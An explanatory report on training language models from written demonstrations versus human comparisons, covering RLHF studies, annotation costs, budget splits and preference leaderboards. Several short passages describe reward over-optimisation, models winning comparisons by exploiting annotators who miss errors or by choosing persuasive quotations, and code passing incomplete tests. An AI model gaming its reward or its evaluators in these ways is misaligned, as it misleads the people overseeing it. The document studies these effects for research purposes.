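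Real imitators can do worse than this. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons, two of which concern the training objective. The objective rewards a model for reproducing every demonstration, including the poor ones. It also doesn't distinguish serious errors from trivial ones. Suppose a demonstration says that a clinic opens at "nine", and the model gives "nine" a probability of 0.2 and "ten" 0.8. The loss on that word is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If the demonstration uses "start" and the model gives it 0.2 and "begin" 0.8, the loss is also 1.61, although only the first error would send a patient to the clinic at the wrong time.

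The third reason is that the model trains on text written by people, but in use it has to continue its own text. An odd sentence early in an answer can lead it into a situation that no demonstration covers, and further mistakes may follow.

However, imitators can beat the people they imitate. If nine in ten counsellors give similar good advice, a model that always writes its most probable answer will avoid the tenth counsellor's mistakes. In a study of news summaries by Stiennon and colleagues, annotators gave an average of 5.92 out of 7 to summaries from T5, a Google model fine-tuned to imitate the news sites' own summaries, and 5.54 to the summaries it had imitated. T5 copied heavily from the articles, which probably kept it from adding mistakes of its own.

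### How comparisons get past the ceiling

Comparisons give feedback on the model's own answers, which vary in quality. A person can pick out the better answers without being able to write them. If quality follows a bell curve, the better of two randomly drawn answers will on average be 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 16 will be 1.77 above it.

It does require them to recognise it. If an annotator picks the better of two answers with probability p, however close the two are, the average gain is

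0.56 × (2p − 1) standard deviations.

An annotator who is right 73% of the time improves the output by about 0.26 standard deviations per choice. One who guesses doesn't improve it, and one who is wrong more often than right makes it worse.

A developer can train the model towards the chosen answers, collect new answers from the improved model, and repeat. Answers that were rare at first can become common, and the model can begin to produce better answers that it would almost never have written originally. The rejected answers also contain the model's typical mistakes, which people writing demonstrations may not make.

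For comparisons to work, the model has to produce a decent answer some of the time, which is one reason developers usually start with demonstrations. Over-optimisation can also make the model worse. When Stiennon and colleagues trained models increasingly hard against an early reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher scores went with summaries that annotators liked less.

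Still, some evidence suggests that a reward model measures quality better than the imitation objective does. Stiennon and colleagues tested both on pairs of summaries written by their RLHF models. The summary their SFT model gave the higher probability matched the annotators' preference no more than half the time, while the larger reward model's pick matched it 62% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their SFT models began to get worse at predicting unseen demonstrations after one pass through the data, but annotators liked the models' answers better with more training, so the researchers trained for 16 passes.

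### Does imitation teach a model to invent?

A different argument concerns facts. Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, was puzzled that reinforcement learning should work better than learning from demonstrations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), he explains that he came to think models like ChatGPT require it, for a reason he takes from a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

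Suppose an annotator writes a demonstration that correctly names the architect of a small town hall. If the model already learned the name from its training text, SFT trains it to answer with facts it has learned. If it didn't, the demonstration gives it no general way to work out who designed a building. It may memorise this one name, but it also learns to answer questions about architects with a plausible name, so it makes one up when asked about another unfamiliar town hall.

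The demonstration in this example is true, and an expert on architecture might have written it. The problem is that the annotator knows something the model doesn't. In the opposite case, where the annotator writes "I don't know" in response to a question the model could have answered, SFT teaches the model to withhold knowledge. To avoid both problems, annotators would have to know what the model knows, and they have no practical way to find this out for every question.

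Feedback on the model's own answers doesn't depend on this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. A model with probability p of being right then expects to earn

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

by answering, which is better than 0 only if p is above 3/4. If something inside the model tracks how likely it is to be right, training can teach it to answer above this threshold and to admit ignorance below it.

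This also requires a scorer who can tell right answers from wrong ones. An annotator who has never heard of the town hall may well prefer an answer that confidently gives a name to one that admits ignorance, and comparisons would then reward made-up answers too. The argument therefore supports training on feedback about correctness, which comparisons provide only if annotators know the answer or can find it.

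Later experiments support the part about imitation. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and others fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than answers that fitted what it already knew. As it learned the new facts, it became more likely to answer other questions falsely. The lecture notes *RLHF & Alignment* (2025) warn that fine-tuning on obscure facts risks this, and recommend SFT for teaching behaviour such as style and format rather than new knowledge.

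It is less clear that comparisons fix the problem. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their RLHF-trained models, called InstructGPT, made up information in 21% of answers to tasks such as summarisation, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 had received neither demonstrations nor comparisons, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped. Some commentators have concluded from the same paper that models made up more after RLHF than after SFT alone. The tasks also supplied the text the model was supposed to use, so they didn't test whether a model admits ignorance when answering from memory.

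### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of whether comparisons could train a language model to outdo its demonstrations. They used posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). After filtering, they had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. More than half of the posts came from a forum about relationships.

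The researchers followed the standard RLHF method, using the posters' own summaries as demonstrations and 64,832 comparisons to train the reward models. The annotators were freelancers and workers from two labelling companies. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which helped to expose ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post.

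Annotators preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For an SFT model ten times as large, the figure was only 43%. These headline figures don't include a direct comparison of the two models, but if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, annotators would prefer the smaller model's summaries about 67% of the time.

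A larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with comparisons did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries. To adjust for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted annotators' choices from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate win rates for summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the 6.7B model's win rate fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the SFT model of the same size.

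Annotators also scored summaries for accuracy, coherence, coverage of the important points and overall quality. The RLHF models beat the SFT models on all of these, especially coverage. The 6.7B RLHF model's summaries received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model's and 23% for the posters' own.

These preferences probably reflect real quality to a large extent, because annotators could check each summary against the original post. Annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a set of comparisons that the researchers had also judged, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. On the comparisons behind the headline results, annotators and researchers agreed 73% of the time. The researchers had defined a good summary by their own judgement, so this agreement means that annotators had learned the intended standard about as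 well as the researchers applied it.

The human summaries were weak competition, though, because ordinary Reddit users had written them for their own posts, without training or pay. In one example from the paper, a man asks for advice before a first date at the beach. His own summary mentions the date, the beach and his nerves. The model's summary adds that the couple will cycle there, which affects what he can bring.

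Human-written reference summaries can be poor even when they come from professional publications. On a dataset of news articles, annotators rated the articles' first three sentences 6.23 out of 7 on average, and the reference summaries 5.54. The researchers examined 20 cases in which annotators strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were originally highlights on news sites, where readers could also see the headline. A model that beats such references hasn't necessarily beaten a person who was trying to write a good summary.

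A more serious problem with using the result to rank the two kinds of feedback is that they came from different people. The comparisons came from annotators whom the researchers had trained, monitored and paid for thousands of hours of work, while the demonstrations came from Reddit. A fair test would have paid the same annotators to spend the same time writing careful summaries, then trained an SFT model on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say they didn't run the test because it would have been prohibitively expensive. The gap between 61% and 43% therefore combines the effects of using comparisons and using better-trained people. The experiment shows that comparisons can take a model beyond its original demonstrations, but not that they work better than equally careful demonstrations at the same cost.

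### Contractors' answers as the standard

Ouyang and colleagues used better demonstrations. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the models' answers to about 33,000.

In the paper's best-known result, annotators preferred outputs from a 1.3B-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175B-parameter GPT-3. The 175B version of InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions. But these results show the combined effect of demonstrations and comparisons, since GPT-3 had been trained on neither.

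The 175B SFT model is a better baseline for measuring what comparisons added, because it had already trained on the contractors' demonstrations. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to this model's about 73% of the time. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so InstructGPT hadn't simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it. However, this doesn't show that InstructGPT outdid the contractors who wrote the demonstrations, because the SFT model may have written worse than they did.

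In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tested a model against the people who wrote its demonstrations. They gave versions of GPT-3 a text-based web browser for searching, following links and saving quotations. People used the same browser to answer questions, mostly from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The researchers collected about 6,000 of these demonstrations and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers, each with its supporting quotations.

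Their best model first learned to imitate the demonstrations. For each new question, it wrote 64 answers, and a reward model trained on the comparisons chose one. Annotators preferred the chosen answer to the human demonstrator's 56% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. They preferred it to an answer from the same model without selection 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, these two figures imply that imitation alone would have won only about 37% of the time against the demonstrators. This estimate is rough because the two comparisons may have used different questions, but it suggests that selection took the model from losing to the demonstrators more often than not to winning slightly more often than not.

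Nakano and colleagues conclude that comparisons were essential to passing a 50% preference rate, though they say a model trained only to imitate people might also pass it by being less noisy than they are. They also report that careful tuning of the imitation model closed much of the initial gap between it and a model trained with reinforcement learning. A poorly tuned imitation model can therefore make comparisons look more useful than they are.

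The model also had the advantage of making 64 attempts and submitting the one most likely to please annotators, while each demonstrator submitted a single answer. That is a reasonable way to use a model, but it means the result doesn't show that the model's typical answer was better than a person's.

The researchers also compared the model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, and the model's won 69% of the time. They removed the model's citations and hired new annotators with much shorter instructions, so that the judgements would be closer to those of ordinary readers. They considered this result less meaningful than the 56%, partly because annotators had no references to check and many questions on the forum receive only a few low-effort answers.

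Showing annotators the model's quotations was meant to make accuracy easier to judge, because seeing whether a quoted passage supports a claim takes much less expertise than establishing whether the claim is true. But it also rewards a model for choosing passages that annotators find convincing, even if those passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues didn't directly test whether WebGPT made up less than GPT-3, because they found that annotators had trouble spotting subtle fabrications.

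WebGPT outdid its demonstrators on Reddit questions, but it did worse than people on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3. In one case it found an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

### Meta's claim about writing beyond human ability

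*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) goes further than the OpenAI papers. It argues that a model fine-tuned on written examples can write no better than its most skilled annotators, while a model trained on comparisons can find ways of writing that even they would not have thought of. It adds that people can still judge the results, just as people who aren't skilled artists can appreciate and criticise art. It concludes that when language models write better than human annotators on some tasks, this is "fundamentally driven by RLHF".

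The researchers at first preferred demonstrations, which each carry more information than a comparison. They found that a small number of good demonstrations worked better than millions of examples from other sources, and stopped after collecting 27,540. They then examined 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find that the SFT model's answers were often competitive with the annotators' own. This persuaded them to put more of their annotation effort into comparisons, and they eventually collected more than 1.4 million.

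The process closely followed the repeated selection described above. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two versions of the model, chose one and recorded how much better it was. New comparisons arrived every week, so the team could update the reward model as the chat model's answers changed. For most of the project, the team sampled several of the model's answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one that the reward model scored highest, instead of on a human demonstration.

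Selection could also narrow what the model learned. The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhymes. The team had trained it only on answers from the version before it. They reduced the problem by adding the best answers from all previous versions.

The evidence for the broader claim is thin. Touvron and colleagues show that low-scoring answers became rarer as training progressed, but that is expected after repeatedly selecting high-scoring answers, and it doesn't compare the model with human writers. They also cite two 2023 studies of ChatGPT. Gilardi and others tested it on labelling text, and Huang and others tested it on identifying and explaining hateful posts. These are narrow tests of writing at best. Neither study compared versions of one model trained with and without comparisons, so they can't show that RLHF was responsible for ChatGPT's performance.

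The check of 180 examples counts slightly against the claim, because the SFT model was already competitive with human annotators before RLHF. That may have been because it had learned to write from a vast amount of text before it saw any demonstrations. Comparisons may have helped it improve further, as Touvron and colleagues argue, but in a convincing test, independent judges would compare skilled writers' answers with the model's answers from before and after RLHF.

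### When is a preferred answer a better one?

A win rate above 50% shows that annotators liked the model's answers more. Whether the answers were better depends on what the annotators could see. To illustrate this with invented numbers, imagine pairs of answers in which either the model or a human expert has made a factual error, but not both. The expert is right in 60% of the pairs, but the model writes more clearly in 80% of them. Annotators notice the error 60% of the time and choose the correct answer when they do. Otherwise, they choose the clearer one. If these things are independent of each other, the model's win rate is

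0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56.

The model wins 56% of the comparisons, the same as WebGPT, although the expert is right more often. If annotators noticed every error, the model would win only 40%. Nothing suggests that WebGPT's actual result arose this way, and its annotators rated it about as accurate as the demonstrators. But a win rate alone doesn't show whether a model is better in every respect or wins because annotators miss errors.

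This worry applies less to the Reddit summaries because the post contained nearly everything annotators needed. WebGPT's quotations were a partial check, but they could mislead annotators if the sources were wrong or one-sided. Many of InstructGPT's prompts asked for stories or brainstorming, where readers' preferences are a large part of what "better" means. Preferences are a much poorer guide for a technical question that the annotator couldn't answer.

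When a question has a checkable answer, developers can use a program to score the model's response. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) covers this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), alongside RLHF. Because annotators don't have to recognise a good solution, a model can improve on problems that they could neither solve nor judge. The method is only as reliable as the check, since code that passes incomplete tests may still contain serious errors.

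*Lecture 1*, from the slides that accompany Lambert's book, gives a sample outline of post-training that starts with instruction tuning (a form of SFT), followed by RLHF and then RLVR. In such a recipe, demonstrations give the model a usable way of answering, comparisons adjust qualities that people can judge but not easily define, and automatic rewards improve performance where correctness can be checked. So if a current model writes better code than its annotators, comparisons may have contributed little to that ability.

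Comparisons remain useful where no such check exists, as with the career ideas. Lambert argues that preference data is hard to replace because developers can't write down a precise formula for what people want from an answer.

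## What does a comparison cost, and how many written examples are still needed?

Comparisons save little money, if any, on short tasks, though developers often choose them because they expect them to be cheap. They save more on expert work, where judging an answer can take about a quarter as long as writing one. But a model learns less from a comparison than from a written example, so a developer with a fixed budget still has to decide how much to spend on each.

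### Prices for short tasks

Researchers usually cite prices from crowd work. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) uses a price of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written example, taken from a 2021 paper on Dynabench, a platform where people write short examples to test language models. For a human comparison, it uses $0.67, which other researchers reported in 2024 for Google Cloud's annotation service.

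They conclude from these figures that a written example costs one to two times as much as a comparison. But dividing the written example's $0.50 and $1.00 by the comparison's $0.67 gives about 0.75 and 1.5, so the written example is cheaper at the lower price. The two prices also come from different tasks, so even the corrected ratio is weak evidence of what a developer would pay for both kinds of label on the same prompts. Raghavendra and colleagues had a more direct figure for data made with GPT-4o, which cost them $0.0023 for each written maths answer and $0.0011 for each comparison, or about 2 to 1.

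Comparisons save little time on short tasks, because annotators spend much of their time reading. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions described images. Choosing between captions was not significantly faster than rating them one at a time, which took about 10 seconds each, probably because a comparison involved about twice as much reading. The contractors who compared robot clips in 2017 had nothing to read and needed only 3 to 5 seconds per comparison.

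### Prices for expert work

Many AI developers now buy feedback from professionals through recruiters such as Mercor. Mercor's AI training jobs pay an average of $105 an hour, and up to $350 for psychiatry, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that lawyers can earn $400 an hour.

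Most people who train AI earn far less. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* reports figures from Deel, a payroll and hiring company, showing that 30% earn $15 to $20 an hour and only 6% earn more than $100. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* cites Mercor's summary of the market, which lists rates of $12 to $25 for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed experts.

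These rates mostly depend on who does the work and for whom. They rarely distinguish writing from judging, since many jobs involve both. The psychiatry job consists of designing clinical scenarios and evaluating a model's responses to them. A video editor interviewed in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* took a job advertised at up to $45 an hour, and has written captions for video clips and rated AI-generated videos. The choice of platform can make a much bigger difference. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed jobs open to US residents in law, medicine and finance, with median rates that ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

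If an hour of judging costs about the same as an hour of writing, a developer saves money only when judging takes less time or when someone paid less can do it. The best available timings come from *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark built from professional work. Experts completed the tasks, and other experts from the same occupation compared the results without knowing who or what had produced them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the times as 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to grade one, or 27% as long.

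At Mercor's average rate of $105 an hour, the written work would cost about $707 and the comparison about $191. CBS News gives a rate of $50 an hour for generalist reviewers. At that rate the comparison would cost $91 if a generalist could judge equally fast, but a generalist may not be able to tell which of two legal briefs is sound. The GDPval graders also wrote detailed justifications for their choices. An annotator who only had to pick one would finish sooner, but would be more likely to miss errors that take a close reading to find.

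Comparing outputs instead of writing them saves time, but much less than some examples of easy judging suggest. Leike estimated that reviewing conference papers took about 1% as long as writing them.

### How much one comparison tells

A comparison carries less than its maximum of one bit if the annotator might be wrong. Suppose each annotator picks the better answer with probability p and their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree if they are both right or both wrong, which has probability

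p² + (1 − p)².

If they agree 75% of the time, p is about 0.85. Assuming that either answer was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, the information in one label is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.4 bits.

The amount of information in a comparison depends on the pair. In OpenAI's summarisation project, agreement was 80% on the easiest comparisons and 65% on the hardest. At those rates, an easy comparison carried 0.49 bits and a hard one 0.23.

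A developer can pay several people to judge the same pair. If each is right 85% of the time, a majority of three is right about 94% of the time. But three labels on one pair supply at most one bit of information, while one label on each of three pairs supplies about 1.2 bits in total. By this measure, labelling new pairs is better for training data. Repeated labels make more sense for a small test set, where every wrong label affects the result.

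The assumption that errors are independent is optimistic. If annotators share a mistake, as in the example of the two medicines, their labels carry less information about the truth than the agreement rate implies.

Llama 2 suggests that a developer can learn little from comparisons between two answers of similar quality. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators how much better the chosen answer was, on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". They then measured how often their helpfulness reward model picked the same answer as the annotator.

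| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Reward model agrees |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. At 80.7%, the reward model's prediction provides about 0.29 bits of information about the annotator's choice, and at 54.7% it provides less than 0.01 bits. The figures don't show whether the drop came from the model or the annotators. If annotators choose almost at random between two nearly equal answers, no reward model could predict their choices well.

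A developer who buys comparisons between very similar answers may pay full price for labels that are mostly noise. Pairs in which one answer is obviously better are not much more useful, because the reward model probably ranks them correctly already. The best pairs are those that the reward model is likely to misrank but annotators can judge fairly easily, such as pairs in which one summary is fluent but contradicts the post it summarises.

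Each judgement can also provide more information if annotators say how much better one answer is. With four strengths in each direction, there are eight possible responses, which raises the maximum from one bit to three. Touvron and colleagues used these ratings in training by requiring a larger gap between the two answers' scores when annotators saw a larger difference.

A written answer contains far more bits than a comparison. Picking one answer from 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits, or 25 comparisons at 0.4 bits each, and there are many more than 1,024 ways to answer the question about career ideas. At GDPval's times, making 25 comparisons would take nearly seven times as long as writing one answer. But much of the information in a written answer concerns arbitrary choices of wording, while comparisons concern differences that an annotator cared about. Researchers can't tell from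 bit counts which kind of data improves a model more per dollar, so they have to train models on each kind and compare the results.

### How to split a budget

Raghavendra and colleagues used more than 1,000 training runs to test how a developer with a pretrained model, a supply of prompts and a fixed budget should divide that budget between demonstrations for SFT and comparisons for a later round of DPO. The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and the share spent on demonstrations was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with smaller models from the same families as a check.

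The researchers trained and tested each model on one of four tasks. For summarising Reddit posts and answering questions helpfully, they used GPT-4o to judge how often the model's output was better than a reference answer. For following precise instructions and solving school maths problems, they used benchmarks that measure accuracy.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons did better, and the best mixtures usually contained more comparisons than demonstrations. On three of the tasks, a set of 5,000 examples that was one-quarter demonstrations did as well as a set of 20,000 that was three-quarters demonstrations.

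When the researchers applied DPO directly to pretrained models, without any demonstrations, small models barely improved on any task. Larger ones eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but improved only modestly at maths. Moving less than 10% of the budget to demonstrations raised performance on maths benchmarks by 15% to 20%.

To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the maths responses by hand. The pretrained model often gave an answer with no working, even when the prompt told it to reason step by step. After DPO with 10,000 comparisons, the model showed some working but did not reliably follow the required format or get many more answers right. The KL penalty probably contributed, since it held the model close to a starting model that rarely showed its working. Lowering β helped slightly, but a small number of demonstrations helped much more, because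 they gave DPO a starting model that already wrote answers in the right form.

The researchers also varied the price of a demonstration from a fifth of the price of a comparison to ten times as much. In most of these cases it was best to buy some demonstrations first and spend the rest of the budget on comparisons. Spending most of the money on demonstrations was best only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons. The mistake in the paper's ratio for human labels therefore has little effect on its advice, since the range it tested includes both 0.75 and 1.5. The range also includes 3.7, the ratio that GDPval's times imply for expert work.

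Several features of the study limit how widely its results apply. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. The study tested only two methods of learning from preferences, DPO and the similar KTO, so it didn't cover a separate reward model or repeated rounds of comparisons on the model's new answers. GPT-4o produced some of the labels and also judged the results on summarisation and helpfulness. On maths, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone. The study also didn't vary the reliability of the labels, which could change the best split.

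The comparisons in these experiments may also teach a model more than a person's judgement. Raghavendra and colleagues used fixed sets of answers. If a stronger model wrote the winning answer in a pair, DPO makes the trained model more likely to write that answer, so the pair works partly like a demonstration. Comparisons between the model's own answers might not have worked as well.

A follow-up suggests that the exact split matters less. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on similar tasks with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and looked for every split that came close to the best one. On most tasks, splits covering 55% to 75% of the possible range scored within 10% of the best result. The pattern also held for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores new answers from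 the model during training. The range of acceptable splits generally widened when demonstrations were assumed to cost up to ten times as much as comparisons.

Ten per cent is a loose standard, though. If the best split solves 80% of maths problems, one that solves 72% counts as close. Wang and colleagues also scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary. This favours models that imitate the reference and may hide the benefit of comparisons.

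Their most practical result is that a developer can find a good split by testing on a small model. They tried five splits on the smallest model in a family and took the midpoint of those that scored within 5% of the best. In 94.3% of cases, this split also came within 5% of the best result for the larger model. Training adds little to the total cost. Wang and colleagues estimate that it costs at most $0.0003 per example, compared with $0.50 to $1.00 for human annotation.

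### Making a few written examples go further

One way to reduce the cost of demonstrations is to use fewer and choose them more carefully. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and others trained LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, on 1,000 carefully selected prompts and answers, without any comparisons. Most of these examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. People judged LIMA's answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

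In LIMA, Zhou and others argued that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs demonstrations mainly to learn the style in which to answer. LIMA shows that a small set of demonstrations can be enough for a useful assistant. If experts wrote all 1,000 answers at GDPval's pace and Mercor's average rate, the set would cost about $707,000, which a large developer can afford. But the researchers didn't train a version of LIMA with comparisons, so we can't conclude that comparisons would have added nothing. Raghavendra and others later found that models keep improving with more demonstrations, following a power law in which each further gain takes much more data than the last. It may therefore be sensible to start buying comparisons after a thousand demonstrations, even though more demonstrations would still help.

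In 2024, Omar Shaikh and others introduced DITTO, which needs fewer than ten demonstrations from a user. It assumes that the user's examples are better than anything the model writes, so it can create comparisons without asking anyone to judge. The model answers the same prompts, and DITTO ranks each answer below the user's example. It also treats answers from later in training as better than earlier ones. On average, DITTO's win rates were 19 percentage points higher than those of methods such as SFT and putting the examples in the prompt.

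These tests concerned personal style, as in emails and blog posts, where a person's own writing is a reasonable standard. It is a less suitable standard for a model meant to outdo the people who write its examples, because DITTO trains the model to prefer the demonstration even when the model's own answer is better.

Annotators can also write corrections. In a method that Jérémy Scheurer and others introduced in 2022, a person reads a summary and describes what is wrong with it, for example that it omits the couple's plan to cycle to the beach. The model writes several revised versions, the system selects the one that best follows the correction, and SFT trains the model on that version. With only 100 corrections, the researchers brought a version of GPT-3 to roughly human level at summarising. In a larger experiment in 2023, corrections and comparisons together worked better than either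 alone.

A correction identifies the flaw in an answer, whereas a model trained on comparisons has to infer it from many pairs. A correction also takes less writing than a full answer. But the annotator has to notice the flaw and understand it well enough to explain it, so corrections need at least as much expertise as comparisons.

Developers have since begun paying experts to write down their standards. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train AI, describes a Mercor project with several hundred workers. For each task, they wrote a question that a user might ask, an ideal answer, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, which is expensive for one example, but a model can use the list to grade any number of later answers, so the cost per judgement falls with every use. Experts therefore still write example answers,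 but they now also write the criteria for judging other answers.

### When machines do the writing

A model can now write a draft in minutes, but an expert still needs time to judge it. On GDPval's tasks, according to *Counting the Bandages*, GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft, and an expert's review took 109 minutes. If every draft were acceptable, an expert who reviewed each one would finish about 3.6 times as fast as an expert who did the work alone. A model that wrote instantly would raise this only to 3.7, because the review would take just as long. But experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39% of the time, and if the reviewer had to redo all the other tasks from scratch, the process would be only about 1.1 times as fast as working alone.

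Judging may also become harder as text becomes easier to produce. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, points out that peer reviewers used to treat clear, thorough prose as a sign of careful research because it took months to produce. Now anyone can generate such prose, so it no longer separates good papers from bad ones, and one author can produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but software development offers evidence of what happens when writing speeds up and reviewing doesn't.

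In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, AI tools were writing about 90% of the pull requests.

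The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but came to approve about twice as many without comment as before. Approving a change takes one click, much like choosing between two answers, and you can't tell from a record of approvals how carefully anyone read the code.

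The extra work also created delays. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. He and colleagues can't rule out that these changes were more complex in ways they didn't measure. The company is also unusual because it didn't limit spending on commercial AI coding tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest.

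Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, these measures count only problems that somebody noticed and acted on, so they would miss an undiscovered security flaw.

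## Can comparative ratings replace expert grading when AI is evaluated?

People who evaluate AI models, like people who train them, can pay experts to grade answers or ask whoever is available which of two answers is better. The second method has produced the best-known ranking of chatbots, and it measures fairly well how much people like an answer. It measures accuracy and professional quality much less well, so evaluators who use comparisons for expert work still need experts to make them.

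### How a preference leaderboard works

In April 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. A visitor who types in the request for career ideas gets two lists from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either list, call a tie or mark both as bad, and only then sees which models wrote them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they ask for comparisons because it is hard to get so many people to apply one marking scheme consistently.

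Visitors choose the prompts, so developers can't train on a fixed set of test questions, but there is no answer key. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models.

The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time. To reduce the number of votes needed, Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. It then gives less weight to votes on frequently drawn pairs, so that they don't dominate the result. In a simulation, drawing pairs at random took 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the models' win rates with the same precision, but only 5% more to estimate their scores.

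Each score has a margin of error. In the 2024 paper, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported the standings for 9–15 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1526 ± 10, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1522 ± 5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1507 ± 6. Its interval ended at 1513, below both Gemini intervals, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. But the differences are small. The scores imply that voters would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to the tenth-placed model only 54% of the time, and to the 24th-placed model 56% of the time.

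### Do voters agree with experts?

Chiang and colleagues took 160 of the site's comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model and had graduate students at Berkeley judge them again. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent 3 to 5 minutes on each pair. The paper calls them experts, although they can't have been experts on everything that visitors ask about.

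Voters agreed with the experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the difference to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

However, some of this agreement would occur even if voters and experts never noticed the same things. If two people each choose GPT-4-Turbo 80% of the time for unrelated reasons, they will still agree 68% of the time. The last column below repeats this calculation with the win rates the paper reports. It ignores ties, and counting them would lower the expected figures.

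| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Who is compared | Observed agreement | Expected if choices were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 73% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 74% | 67% |
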